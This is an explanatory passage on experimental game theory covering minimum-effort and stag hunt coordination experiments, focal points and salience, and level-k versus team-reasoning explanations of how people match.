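Those three answers don't depend on the number of partners, but the equal-chances answer does. Suppose a player thinks that each partner independently picks one of the seven levels, with equal chances for each. Raising one's effort by a level costs 0.10 and brings in 0.20 if every partner is at the new level or above, so it is worth doing only if the chance of that is more than one half. With *k* partners, the chance that all of them choose *e* or more is ((8 − *e*)/7)^*k*.

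With one partner, the chance that the partner chooses at least 4 is 4/7, and the chance of at least 5 is 3/7, so the player chooses 4. With five partners, the chance that all of them choose at least 2 is (6/7)^5, or about 0.46, so the player chooses 1.

| Number of partners | Best effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 |
| 5 or more | 1 |

As in the three-hunter stag hunt, "equal chances" can also apply to the lowest effort among the partners. A player who thinks this lowest effort is equally likely to be any level should choose 4 in a group of any size, because the partners can then be treated as a single partner.

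As with the ten stag hunters, choosing a high number in a large group makes sense only if the others are very reliable. If fifteen partners independently choose either 1 or 7, then 7 is better than 1 only when each is more than 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

### What the groups did

*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the experiments. The subjects were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, who played up to ten rounds in groups of 14 to 16. In most sessions, they learned only the lowest effort after each round. Most groups then played five rounds in which effort cost nothing, followed by five with the original cost. Finally, some subjects played in pairs, either with the same partner throughout or with a new one each round.

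The table gives the percentage of subjects who chose each effort in the first round of each series, and what happened later.

| Effort | Large group | Large group, effort free | Large group, cost restored | Changing pairs | Fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | 84 | 25 | 37 | 42 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 17 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
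| 2 | 5 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 37 | 23 | 26 |
| Later | 72% at 1 by round 10 | 96% at 7 by round 5 | 84% at 1 by round 5 | no clear trend | 90% at 7 within seven rounds |

In the first round of the first series, only 2 of the 107 subjects took the secure action. Another 18 chose 4, the minimax-regret effort. The most common choices were 5 and 7. Crawford interprets 5 as a cautious but hopeful response from people unsure whether everyone else would find 7 obvious.

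The subjects were too hopeful. Someone who joined fourteen of them picked at random would have done best with effort 2, earning about 0.75 on average, compared with about 0.56 for effort 5 and 0.36 for effort 7. Although few people chose 1 or 2, a group of fifteen was likely to contain at least one of them.

The subjects understood the payoffs. When effort was free, an effort of 7 could never do worse than a lower one, and 84 per cent chose it at once. They lacked knowledge of each other, which is usually the only uncertainty experimenters try to leave. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), for example, experimenters told 606 students at Purdue University that everyone had the same instructions and that nobody would deceive them.

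Each group had also just played rounds with free effort, in which nearly everyone chose 7. Yet when the cost returned, only a quarter of the subjects chose 7 and more than a third chose 1. They now had two precedents, one good and one bad, and could not tell which the others would follow.

### First choices and learned ones

Opening choices in these games fit payoff dominance better than they fit caution. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, tested several models against the first-round data from this experiment and a related one. Among models in which players aim for an equilibrium but make errors, those using the payoff-dominant equilibrium fit better than those using the risk-dominant or maximin one. They usually also fit better than level-k models, in which the lowest-level player chooses by instinct and each higher-level player best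 responds to a partner who thinks one step less. Models also fit better when they assumed that people treat the others' choices as perfectly correlated, as if they faced a single partner. That would help explain why so few subjects in the large groups started low.

In the first round of a ten-round series, a player may choose a high effort to encourage the others, so opening choices may make people look more trusting than they would be in a single encounter. *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of coordination experiments, describes a stag hunt experiment by Clark and Sefton that measured this effect. In the first round, 60 per cent of subjects who would keep the same partner took the risky action, compared with 30 per cent of those who would change partners.

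Crawford proposes a learning model to explain the decline that followed in the large groups. Everyone hears the same minimum but interprets it a little differently. In the next round, each player will most likely choose that minimum, but may go somewhat above or below it. These differences fade as players gain experience.

In large groups, people mostly push the minimum down. It can rise only if everyone at the bottom moves up and everyone else stays above the old level, but a single player going lower can make it fall. With fourteen players above the minimum, each with a 5 per cent chance of dropping below it, the minimum falls with probability 1 − 0.95^14, or 0.51. In the first series, it fell in 9 of the 13 rounds in which it was not already at 1. It rose only once in the 102 rounds that large groups played with costly effort.

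Pairs behave differently because a player at the minimum knows they may be the one holding the pair back. In the changing pairs, subjects at their pair's minimum raised their effort by 1.1 on average in the next round, while those above it lowered theirs by 1.0. These changes roughly cancelled out, and efforts showed no clear trend. In fixed pairs, a player can also choose a high effort in the hope that the partner will follow next time.

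Crawford's account also fits a companion experiment, in which players in groups of nine earned more the closer their effort was to the group's median. One person's unusual choice rarely moves a median, and upward and downward deviations tend to offset each other. In all 27 series, the median stayed where it was in the opening round. In the minimum-effort game, by contrast, large groups ended up near the lowest effort even when they started higher.

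### When effort costs more

Changing the cost of effort does not change the game's equilibria as long as the cost stays below the benefit of raising the minimum. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, tested whether it changes behavior. In each of ten rounds, they paired students at random and had each student choose an effort from 110 to 170. Each student earned the lower of the two efforts, in cents, minus a cost for each unit of their own effort. That cost was 1/4 cent in three sessions and 3/4 cent in three others.

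First-round choices did not differ significantly between the two costs, and the averages began near the middle of the range. By the fifth round, the averages clearly differed. Over the last three rounds, average effort was 159 with the low cost and 126 with the high cost.

Maximin gives 110 at both costs, and payoff dominance gives 170. Minimax regret and equal chances fit much better, both giving 155 at the low cost and 125 at the high one. A player who goes *d* units above the partner loses *d* times the unit cost, and a player who stops *d* units short loses *d* times the difference between the unit benefit and the unit cost. The high cost therefore makes overshooting worse than falling short. These two rules describe where the students ended up but not where they began, though one high-cost session finished at 112 and another at 135.

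Goeree and Holt also propose a test for groups of any size. They multiply the number of players by the cost of a unit of effort, measured as a share of what a player gains when the group's minimum effort rises by one unit. Effort should fall if the result is above 1 and rise if it is below 1. The test comes from treating the group as if it were maximizing one player's output minus everybody's costs. In a two-player, two-action game, it makes the same prediction as risk dominance.

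| Game | Players × cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Texas groups of 14 to 16, effort free | 0 | Nearly all rose to 7 |
| Virginia groups of three, cost 1/10 | 0.3 | Effort rose to the top |
| Texas pairs with changing partners | 1 | No clear trend |
| Virginia groups of three, cost 1/2 | 1.5 | Effort fell |
| Texas groups of 14 to 16, cost 1/2 | 7 to 8 | Most fell to 1 |

The Virginia groups were Goeree and Holt's own, and each of the two three-player rows comes from a single session of twelve subjects. They cite an earlier finding by Knez and Camerer that coordination worsens most when a group grows from two people to three. Their test explains this finding. The cost in that experiment was one half, so adding a third player raised the product of group size and cost from 1 to 1.5. With a cost of 1/10, the product would still be well below 1 with a third player. Group size can still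 matter beyond three players, as Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more successfully than groups of six over ten rounds.

### How well does risk dominance predict stag hunts?

Early stag hunt experiments seemed to show that people choose the risk-dominant action. In an experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, published in 1992, each player got 1,000 points if both hunted stag, a lone stag hunter got nothing, and a hare hunter always got 800. Stag was the better choice only for a player who was more than 80 per cent sure that the partner would hunt stag too. Without communication, players overwhelmingly chose hare.

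*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) returns to the question with data from eight earlier experiments and a new one. It uses the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still the better choice. In the 1992 game this is 0.2, because a player needs to be 80 per cent confident that the partner will hunt stag. Risk dominance depends only on whether this number is above or below one half.

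The earlier experiments involved 970 subjects who changed partners between rounds and could not communicate. In the first round, between 41 and 91 per cent hunted stag, depending on the payoffs. By the eighth round, the range was 0 to 100 per cent. Subjects hunted stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but in some sessions everyone hunted stag even though hare was risk-dominant. By round eight, the size of the basin predicted play well, and adding whether stag was risk-dominant made no significant difference. In round one, the basin had no significant effect once the analysis included risk dominance. These data are lopsided, though, because stag was risk-dominant in only 2 of the 18 sets of payoffs.

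Dal Bó and colleagues designed their own experiment to cover a wider range of games. Brown University students played 15 rounds, each with sixteen stag hunts on one screen, and never had the same partner twice. Hunting stag together always paid 90 and hunting hare together always paid 60, while the payoffs for hunting alone varied. The table shows six of the sixteen games.

| Lone stag hunter gets | Lone hare hunter gets | Size of stag's basin | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
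|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 65 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 20 | 45 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 40 | 45 | 0.69 | 84% | 96% |

Stag is risk-dominant in the last three games, but in the first of these only 40 per cent chose it by the end, fewer than in the second game, where hare is risk-dominant. In the fifth game, stag rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another, though the payoffs were the same.

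Maximin predicts behavior less well. In the last game, it selects hare, which guarantees 45 while stag guarantees only 40, yet almost everyone ended up hunting stag.

Risk dominance still mattered in this experiment. The basin's size had a large effect on how often people hunted stag when it was above one half, but little effect when it was below. Risk aversion does not explain the results, because paying subjects in chances of winning a fixed prize, which removes the usual reason for avoiding risk, made little difference.

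People's choices depended on whether they played the third game by itself or along with the others. When other students played only that game, stag was more common from the first round and became more so with experience, even though hare was risk-dominant. The effect remained when players had five actions instead of two, so the number of options was probably not the cause. An agent that relies only on the payoff table would predict the same behavior in both settings.

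The early view was therefore too simple. People do respond to how much doubt about the other player's action an efficient choice can withstand, and they respond more as they gain experience, but a player can't use any single cut-off to predict what a stranger will do.

Efficient play was much more common in an experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio that Devetag and Ortmann describe. Groups of eight played 75 stag hunts in which the safe payoff changed every round, and the experimenters scrambled the action labels so that subjects could not simply repeat a familiar choice. Even when hare, the safe action, was risk-dominant, 65 per cent of choices were efficient in the first ten rounds and about 90 per cent in the last ten. These subjects seem to have learned to follow payoff dominance as a general principle. They also knew that they would keep meeting the same seven people, which may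 have made it easier to trust one another.

### What restores efficient play

Devetag and Ortmann argue that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They accept that the collapse in large groups is real, since several teams have reproduced it with as few as six players. But experimenters have also found many ways to prevent it. Efficient play becomes more common when:

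- the safe action pays less, or the efficient outcome pays more;
- effort costs less, or groups are smaller;
- players can change their effort in finer steps or over more rounds;
- partners stay together, or a successful group grows slowly and newcomers learn its history;
- players can say what they intend to do before they choose.

They argue that people usually have some of this help in real life. That is plausible for colleagues, but less so for strangers who meet once and can't talk.

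An entry fee can help players coordinate on higher effort even if they don't communicate. Suppose everyone knows that each player has paid 0.95 to enter the minimum-effort game. Efforts 1, 2 and 3 earn at most 0.90, so anyone who chooses them is certain to lose money. A player who expects the others to avoid a certain loss can rule those efforts out and choose at least 4. Because the fee is already spent, it changes nobody's best reply, but it gives the players a shared reason to expect higher efforts. In experiments by Cachon and Camerer, an entry fee of this kind completely overcame the coordination failure.

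Other experiments change who plays with whom or how players divide the proceeds. In experiments by Riedl, players in medium-sized and large groups could choose whom to interact with. High performers excluded low performers in the early rounds, who then raised their effort, and groups of every size reached the efficient equilibrium. In *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025), players bargained over what the group produced instead of sharing it equally. Bargaining improved coordination, even though it could have discouraged effort by making the reward less certain.

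Existing relationships help too. Starmer and coauthors measured how close the members of real groups felt to one another and then had them play weakest-link games. The closest groups were very likely to reach the better equilibria. The main reason seemed to be what members expected of each other, more than how much they cared about each other's earnings.

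## How do people match each other when the options pay the same?

In the plain dinner game, the two restaurants differ only in their labels. Players who choose at random meet half the time, but real people often do much better.

Schelling (1980) reports early evidence in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He gave an informal sample of people puzzles in which they had to give the same answer as others they could not talk to. One puzzle was to meet somebody in New York City on a given day, with no place or hour arranged. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

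| Task | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads, 36 of 42 people |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner, 24 of 41 |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555 | 7, just ahead of 100 |
| Write any positive number | 1, two fifths of people |
| Name a sum of money, to be won if all agree | $1,000,000, 12 of 41 |
| Split $100 into two piles | $50 and $50, 36 of 41 |
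| Vote for whoever will get a majority | Robinson, 20 of 22 |

In the voting puzzle, Robinson had led Jones by 29 votes to 28 on an imaginary first ballot, and almost everyone voted for him because of this one-vote lead. Schelling also tried a version in which the two tied at 28, intending to show that a tie makes coordination hard. But 16 of 18 people voted for Jones, apparently because he came earlier on the list.

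An answer to one of these puzzles is right only if enough people give it, so the right answer can vary with the group. Schelling's respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and he thought this might explain their preference for Grand Central, the station where trains from New Haven arrive.

### Picking freely and trying to match

Schelling doubted that people match simply because they have similar tastes. He observed that people who just pick a number tend to choose ones like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1, but people who want to match others mostly choose 1.

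Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared how two groups answered the same questions. The 88 people in one group could answer however they liked, while the 90 in the other each had an unknown partner and earned more if their answers matched their partner's.

| Question | Most common free answer | Most common answer when matching |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
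| A flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |
| A number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| A colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| A boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
| Heads or tails | Heads (76%) | Heads (87%) |

People trying to match converged on the answer that was most common when people chose freely for flowers, names and coins, but on a different answer for years, numbers and colours. For years, they converged on 1990, which was the current year at the time but hadn't stood out among the free choices.

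To compare groups, Mehta and colleagues used a coordination index, which is the probability that two different people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If *N* people answer and *n*ᵢ of them choose option *i*, the index is

the sum over *i* of *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1), divided by *N*(*N* − 1).

Suppose ten people split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one person and then another. Both people chose the first option in 6 × 5 = 30 of these draws, and both chose the second in 3 × 2 = 6. The index is therefore 36/90, or 0.40, compared with 0.33 for people who choose at random. Although 60 per cent of the group chose the same option, two members drawn at random match less than half the time. For Schelling's coin puzzle, the index is 0.75, compared with 0.50 by chance.

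The index is at most the share of the most common answer and at least roughly the square of that share. These bounds show that trying to match made a large difference. For numbers, two people picking freely had at most an 11 per cent chance of agreeing, while two people trying to match had at least a 16 per cent chance. The corresponding figures are 8 and 37 per cent for years, and 9 and 25 per cent for boys' names.

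### What makes an option stand out

Uniqueness is one of several features that recur among the answers people converge on. Schelling gave people maps and asked where they would go to meet a partner who had the same map. Most chose the crossroads when the map had one crossroads and many houses, and the house when it had one house and many crossroads. On one map with a single house, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

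A unique option attracts attention, but Schelling thought its lack of ambiguity might matter more. Houses may be the most eye-catching things on a map, but if there are three and none stands out, two people who both head for a house have a one in three chance of meeting. A couple who lose each other in a department store can't rely on the lost-and-found desk if the store has several.

An option can also stand out because it is central. People lost on a circular plain might all walk to the middle. Schelling remarks that if the plain had an irregular shape, only someone who knew mathematics well would expect to meet a partner at its centre of gravity.

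Extreme options are often easy to identify too. When people can choose any positive whole number, 1 is the only extreme option because there is no largest number. If they had to choose from 1 to 9, 9 would be just as extreme as 1, and 5 would be in the middle. This may be why Schelling found that a matching game seems to get easier when its list of options becomes infinite.

An option can also stand out because it is the only one that lacks a feature the others share, like a plain cup among patterned ones.

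Even players with no common culture could use some of these features. Schelling cites a 1959 proposal by the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison to listen for radio signals from other civilisations at 1,420 megacycles, the frequency at which neutral hydrogen emits radio waves. They chose this frequency because every observer in the universe must know it.

Mehta and colleagues distinguish kinds of salience by what a player does with such features. An option has primary salience for a player if it comes to mind first, and secondary salience if the player expects it to come to the partner's mind first. It has Schelling salience if the player reaches it through a rule that would produce a match if both players followed it. Suppose Ben has to match a stranger's number. He first thinks of 13, his lucky number, so 13 has primary salience for him. He believes that most people think of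 7, so 7 has secondary salience. He then notices that the rule "choose the smallest" would lead both of them to 1, so 1 has Schelling salience. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* sorts language models' explanations of their choices into similar categories.

People also change the rule they use depending on how the question is asked. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden compared questions that allowed any answer with questions that offered a fixed list. People usually matched more often when they could answer freely, although the researchers had expected the lists to help. Each rule they examined would have produced more matches with a list if everyone had used that rule, but people tended to use different rules for the two kinds of question. For example, someone who would say "rose" when free to name any flower might look for the odd one out in a list of rose, tulip, daisy and cactus.

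### Predicting the partner, or thinking as a pair

In 1936, John Maynard Keynes illustrated one way of reasoning about such choices with an imagined newspaper competition. Readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average. A competitor should choose the faces they expect others to choose, rather than the ones they find prettiest. Since the others are doing the same, the competitor may also try to predict which faces the others expect people to choose.

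Level-k models treat this as a series of steps:

1. A level-0 player does not think about the partner and takes the option with primary salience.
2. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner, and so takes the option that such a partner is most likely to take.
3. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner and matches that partner's choice, and so on for higher levels.

Cognitive hierarchy models are similar to level-k models, but players expect the others to be a mixture of all the levels below their own. In most simple matching games, the two models make the same prediction.

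Both explain how a slight common leaning can produce a high rate of matching. Suppose 60 per cent of people would go to Luigi's on instinct. Two people who follow their instincts then meet with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Now suppose four in five people think at least one step ahead and guess the leaning correctly. They all go to Luigi's, along with 60 per cent of the rest, so 92 per cent of people go there and two people chosen at random meet with probability 0.85.

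This fits the answers "rose", "John" and "heads", which were already the most common free choices. The number 1 is harder to explain, because a level-1 player who knew what people pick freely would write 7. The model can still account for 1 if people wrongly believe that others would pick it, so the test has to measure what people expect as well as what they choose.

Schelling thought that Keynes had described the right problem but not the right solution. In a matching game, he argued, a player isn't trying to forecast average opinion. The player is looking for a clue that both can recognise as the one to use. Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach later developed this idea into theories of team reasoning, which work differently from level-k models:

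1. The player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what my partner will do?"
2. The player compares the rules that both could follow, such as "write your favourite number" and "write the smallest number", by how well the pair would do if both followed them.
3. The player carries out their own part of the best rule without first predicting the partner's choice.

When two people try to write the same positive whole number, each writes 1, because they will always match if both pick the smallest number but rarely if both pick their favourites. They do this even if neither would otherwise have thought of 1.

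Level-k models keep standard game theory's assumption that each person chooses as an individual but drop its assumption that everyone is fully rational, as Bardsley and Ule (2017) explain in *Focal points revisited*. Team reasoning puts no limit on how clever the players are, but it departs from the individualism that economists usually assume.

### How players describe their options

Both approaches need an account of what the players think their options are. Bacharach called the descriptions that occur to a person their frame, and argued that people can choose only among those descriptions. Someone who sees ten identical bottles can decide to take a bottle, but can't pick a particular one in a way that a partner could copy.

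Bardsley and Ule give the example of a game with four options. Matching on any of three options labelled 10 pays each player 10, and matching on the fourth, labelled 9, pays each player 9. If nothing distinguishes the three 10s, a player really has only two choices, "any 10" and "the 9". Two players who both choose "any 10" match a third of the time.

| | Partner: any 10 | Partner: the 9 |
|---|---|---|
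| Any 10 | 3.33 | 0 |
| The 9 | 0 | 9 |

For a pair who see the game this way, both taking the 9 is the better equilibrium. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) found in *Explaining focal points* that the 9 was the most common choice. The game is a small version of the lever game, so the result suggests that many people would pull the odd lever.

The frame also changes what the equal-chances rule recommends, because the rule depends on how the player counts the possibilities, as it did with hunting hare in the wood or in the meadow. A player who gives the partner an equal chance of taking each of the four options expects 2.5 from any particular 10 and 2.25 from the 9, so a 10 is better. A player who instead gives equal chances to "any 10" and "the 9" expects 1.67 from any particular 10 and 4.5 from the 9, so the 9 is much better.

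Bacharach's theory also allows for features that only some people notice. Suppose there are two red bottles and eight green ones, and one of the green bottles has a small chip. Everyone sees the colours, but each person notices the chip only with probability *v*. People who don't notice it should take a red bottle, which gives two such people an even chance of matching. If everyone who notices the chip takes the chipped bottle, each of them matches with probability *v*. If they all take a red bottle instead, each matches with probability 1/2. The chipped bottle is therefore the better choice only when *v* is above one half, meaning the partner is more likely than not to notice the chip.

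### The favourite and the odd one out

The explanations predict different choices when the option people like best is not the one that stands out from the group. Bardsley and colleagues gave people the list Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. Suppose that half of people picking freely would take Ferrari, a quarter Porsche, a fifth Jaguar and one in twenty Ford.

| Explanation | What the player reasons from | Choice |
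|---|---|---|
| Level-k, starting from favourites | A level-0 partner most likely takes Ferrari | Ferrari |
| Level-k, starting from random choice among four brands | Each brand has a 1/4 chance | No prediction |
| Level-k, starting from random choice between two classes | "The ordinary brand" matches with probability 1/2, "a luxury brand" with 1/6 | Ford |
| Team reasoning with the same two classes | Both taking "the ordinary brand" always matches | Ford |

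People trying to match chose Ford most often. This counts against the version of level-k that starts from favourites. But a level-1 player who thinks in terms of the two classes would also choose Ford, so the result does not show that people reason as a team.

Team reasoning does not always lead to Ford either. A pair could also follow the rule "take the most popular brand", which guarantees a match if both have the same brand in mind. If 70 per cent of people think Ferrari is the most popular, 20 per cent Porsche and 10 per cent Jaguar, two people who follow this rule match with probability 0.54. The odd-one-out rule does better if at least three quarters of people see Ford as the odd one. The theory is harder to refute because its predictions depend on which rules occur to team reasoners and how clear each rule seems to them.

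### Amsterdam and Nottingham

Bardsley and colleagues designed two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, to test whether people match by predicting instinctive choices or by reasoning as a team. They used three tasks with the same sets of options. In the pick task, people simply chose an option. In the guess task, they tried to name the option that a partner had picked. In the coordinate task, two people tried to choose the same option.

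The guess task provides evidence that was missing from the earlier work. If people use level-k reasoning from favourites, someone who wants to match should choose whatever they think a partner would pick. Answers in the coordinate task should then resemble answers in the guess task, even when people's guesses are wrong. Team reasoners may give different answers in the two tasks, because a rule that helps two people match doesn't help them predict someone who isn't trying to match. In the car example, a team reasoner could guess Ferrari but choose Ford when coordinating.

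The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, but the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about their reasoning, and concluded that people reason differently depending on the context of the decision. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) later tested language models on the games from both cities.

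Two strangers may read the same labels, agree about which car is the favourite and which is the odd one out, and still fail to match because they reason differently. If half of a population picks Ferrari and the other half picks Ford, two people drawn at random from it match only half the time, even though people within either half would always match each other.

Bardsley and Ule later tested team reasoning against the other version of level-k, in which people best respond to a partner who chooses at random. The economist Herbert Gintis had argued that this simpler explanation made team reasoning unnecessary. In most matching games, both explanations predict the same choice. Bardsley and Ule point out that two research teams ran similar experiments, using discs divided into segments with one segment shaded differently, and drew opposite conclusions from much the same behavior.

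They therefore used a game that Gintis had proposed. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each wins that amount. If they differ, each loses the larger of the two. Team reasoning leads to 10, since both players win most by naming it. Against a partner who chooses at random, a player who names *k* expects

(2.5*k* − *k*²/2 − 55)/10.

This is −5.2 for 2 and for 3, the two best choices, and −8.0 for 10, the worst. Maximin doesn't favor any number, because a player can lose 10 whatever number they name. Minimax regret favors 10, because the largest regret is 19 for 10 and 20 for every other number.

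The same people played under two conditions. In one, a computer chose the partner's number at random, and the players knew this. In the other, the partner chose freely. A second experiment used harder games of the same kind, to make people doubt how well their partners would reason. The most common behavior fitted team reasoning, not best responses to a random partner, though a lot of variation remained unexplained. In the harder games, a few people seemed to respond to random play.

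But choosing 10 does not prove that a person reasons as a team. Naming 10 is better than naming 2 for any player who expects more than about 12 per cent of partners to name 10 and the rest to choose at random. An individualist who believes that one person in seven is a team reasoner should therefore name 10 too.

### Does salience give a player a reason to act?

People converge on salient options, but Gilbert (1989), a philosopher, argues that reason does not require them to. Her standard example is the dropped telephone call. Suppose Ana made the call, and it stands out to both her and Ben that the original caller should ring back. Ana then knows what Ben notices, but not what he will do about it. If he is purely rational, he will act on it only if he expects her to, so they are back in the regress Lewis described.

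Gilbert accepts that people follow salience and is glad they do, but says that they "act blindly" when they do so. She suggests that people may feel drawn towards the salient option and mistake this pull for a rational requirement.

Someone who knows that people behave in this way has an ordinary reason to choose the salient option. Level-k models end the regress similarly, with a level-0 player who does not reason at all. But the reason to choose the salient option depends on knowing human habits, so it isn't available to the two players in Gilbert's argument, who know only that they are both rational.

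In 1975, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to find a reason for choosing the salient option that does not depend on habit. Suppose there are ten meeting places and one is salient. Gauthier described each player as having two options: seek the salient place, or ignore salience and choose at random. If both seek it, they are certain to meet. If either chooses at random, they have a one in ten chance of meeting. Seeking the salient place is therefore never worse than choosing at random, and it is much better if the other player seeks it too.

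The difficulty is that Ana could also go to the least conspicuous place, which would be the best choice if Ben went there too. She can rule this option out if she knows that nobody thinks that way, but then she is relying on people's habits again.

Schelling argues that rational players should use the labels of the options, because a theory of correct play ought to do at least as well as people manage without it. Game theorists had often assumed that labels should make no difference to a rational player. That makes sense in a contest, where you have to name a card and an opponent wants to guess it, because drawing one at random from the pack protects you. But if a partner wants to guess your card and you want them to succeed, drawing at random gives them only one chance in 52. Gilbert could agree that players do better when they all follow salience and still deny that this gives any one of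 them a reason to do so.

In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Sugden defends following the salient solution by questioning the contrast between reasoning and acting blindly. If all learning from experience depends on a sense of which patterns carry over to new cases, and salience supplies that sense, then Ana's expectation that Ben will follow the salient solution is no more blind than her expectation that drivers will keep right tomorrow. This defence helps players who have some experience to learn from more than it helps two purely rational strangers who have none.

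Team reasoning is a more direct answer to Gilbert. Her regress begins when Ana asks what Ben will do. A team reasoner asks what the two of them should do, and "follow the salient solution" is a good answer because it works if both follow it. Ana then does her part without needing a prediction about Ben to justify it.

This explanation adds the assumption that Ana and Ben both think of themselves as a pair. If Ben reasons as an individual, he still faces the regress, and Ana can't change that by reasoning differently herself. In some games, though, she needs very little confidence that he reasons as part of a team. Suppose she is choosing between a 10 and the 9 in the four-option game, and thinks that Ben either reasons as part of a team and takes the 9, or picks one of the four options at random. The 9 is the better choice if she thinks there is at least a 3 per cent chance that he is a team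 reasoner.

Bardsley and Ule point out that neither team reasoning nor best responses to a random partner can break the tie when there are only two options with equal payoffs. Each option is as unique as the other, so there is no odd one out. When choosing between heads and tails, people still converge on heads, but probably because it comes to mind first. Ana and Ben could look for a rule based on the restaurants' names or positions, but Fabio's comes first alphabetically and Luigi's comes first in the payoff table.

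## When do focal points stop working?

If Ana and Ben like both restaurants equally and only one is famous, they will probably meet at the famous one. Schelling expected the same even if Ana slightly preferred the other. He argued that players who can't talk need a signal and have to accept whichever one is available. Most researchers assumed he was right, at least when the players' preferences differed only a little. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this assumption in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008).

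### A difference of ten cents

In an unpaid pilot in Chicago, people imagined that they and a University of Chicago student would each go to either the Sears Tower, a world-famous skyscraper, or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. If both went to the same building, each would get $100. Ninety per cent chose the Sears Tower, so two participants picked at random would choose the same building 82 per cent of the time.

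In a second version, meeting at the Sears Tower paid player 1 $100 and player 2 $101, and meeting at the AT&T Building reversed these payments. Only about 60 per cent of players in each role chose the Sears Tower, and the match rate fell to 52 per cent. When the larger payment was $110 instead of $101, the match rate was 50 per cent, the same as if each player had chosen by tossing a coin.

The main experiment used real money and plainer labels. Students chose X or Y, knowing that an anonymous classmate had the same instructions and that neither would earn anything unless their choices matched. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of how people reason in unfamiliar games, reports their choices.

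| Both choose X (player 1, player 2) | Both choose Y (player 1, player 2) | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

With equal payoffs, most students chose X. A ten-cent difference in payoffs pushed the match rate below one half. Players in that game could expect about $1.90 each, but would have received at least $5 each if both had chosen X.

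The students also failed in different ways as the difference grew. When it was ten cents, most chose the option that favored their partner, but when it was $1 or $5, most chose the option that favored themselves. In both cases, the two players tended to choose different letters.

### How two considerate players miss each other

Crawford and colleagues explain this pattern with a level-k model. They assume that a level-0 player in either role has a probability *p*, somewhat above one half, of choosing the option that pays that player more. The labels influence the level-0 player only when the payoffs are equal.

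Suppose player 1 gets *a* dollars if both choose Y, and $5 if both choose X. A level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to choose X with probability *p*, so X is worth 5*p* and Y is worth *a*(1 − *p*). X is better when *p* is above *a*/(*a* + 5). This threshold is 0.505 in the ten-cent game, 0.545 in the $6 game and 0.667 in the $10 game. If *p* is 0.52, the ten-cent game goes as follows:

1. A level-1 player 1 compares $2.60 from X with about $2.45 from Y. It chooses X, giving up ten cents for a better chance of matching.
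2. A level-1 player 2 reasons in the same way about player 1's temptation and chooses Y. If these two meet, each gives way to the other and both get nothing.
3. A level-2 player 1 expects player 2 to give way, and so chooses Y. A level-2 player 2 chooses X for the same reason, so these two miss each other as well.
4. The players match only if one is at level 1 and the other at level 2.

In the $6 game, Y is worth $2.88 to a level-1 player 1, so level-1 players now choose their own favourite and level-2 players choose the other player's. This explains why the mistake reverses direction.

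If 70 per cent of players are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, the model predicts every percentage in the three unequal games to within ten points. The predicted match rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent. It can't exceed 50 per cent for any mixture of these two levels, because players at the same level never match.

The model works only if *p* lies between 0.505 and 0.545, a narrow range, and nobody measured *p* separately. It also predicts that everyone will choose X when the payoffs are equal, but a quarter of the students chose Y. Van Elten and Penczynski provide better support. They studied players' reasoning directly and found more level-k reasoning in games where the players' interests conflicted, and more team reasoning in games where they did not.

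Two team reasoners would have coordinated easily in the ten-cent game, because they would have seen that only the labels could help them match and that matching mattered far more than ten cents.

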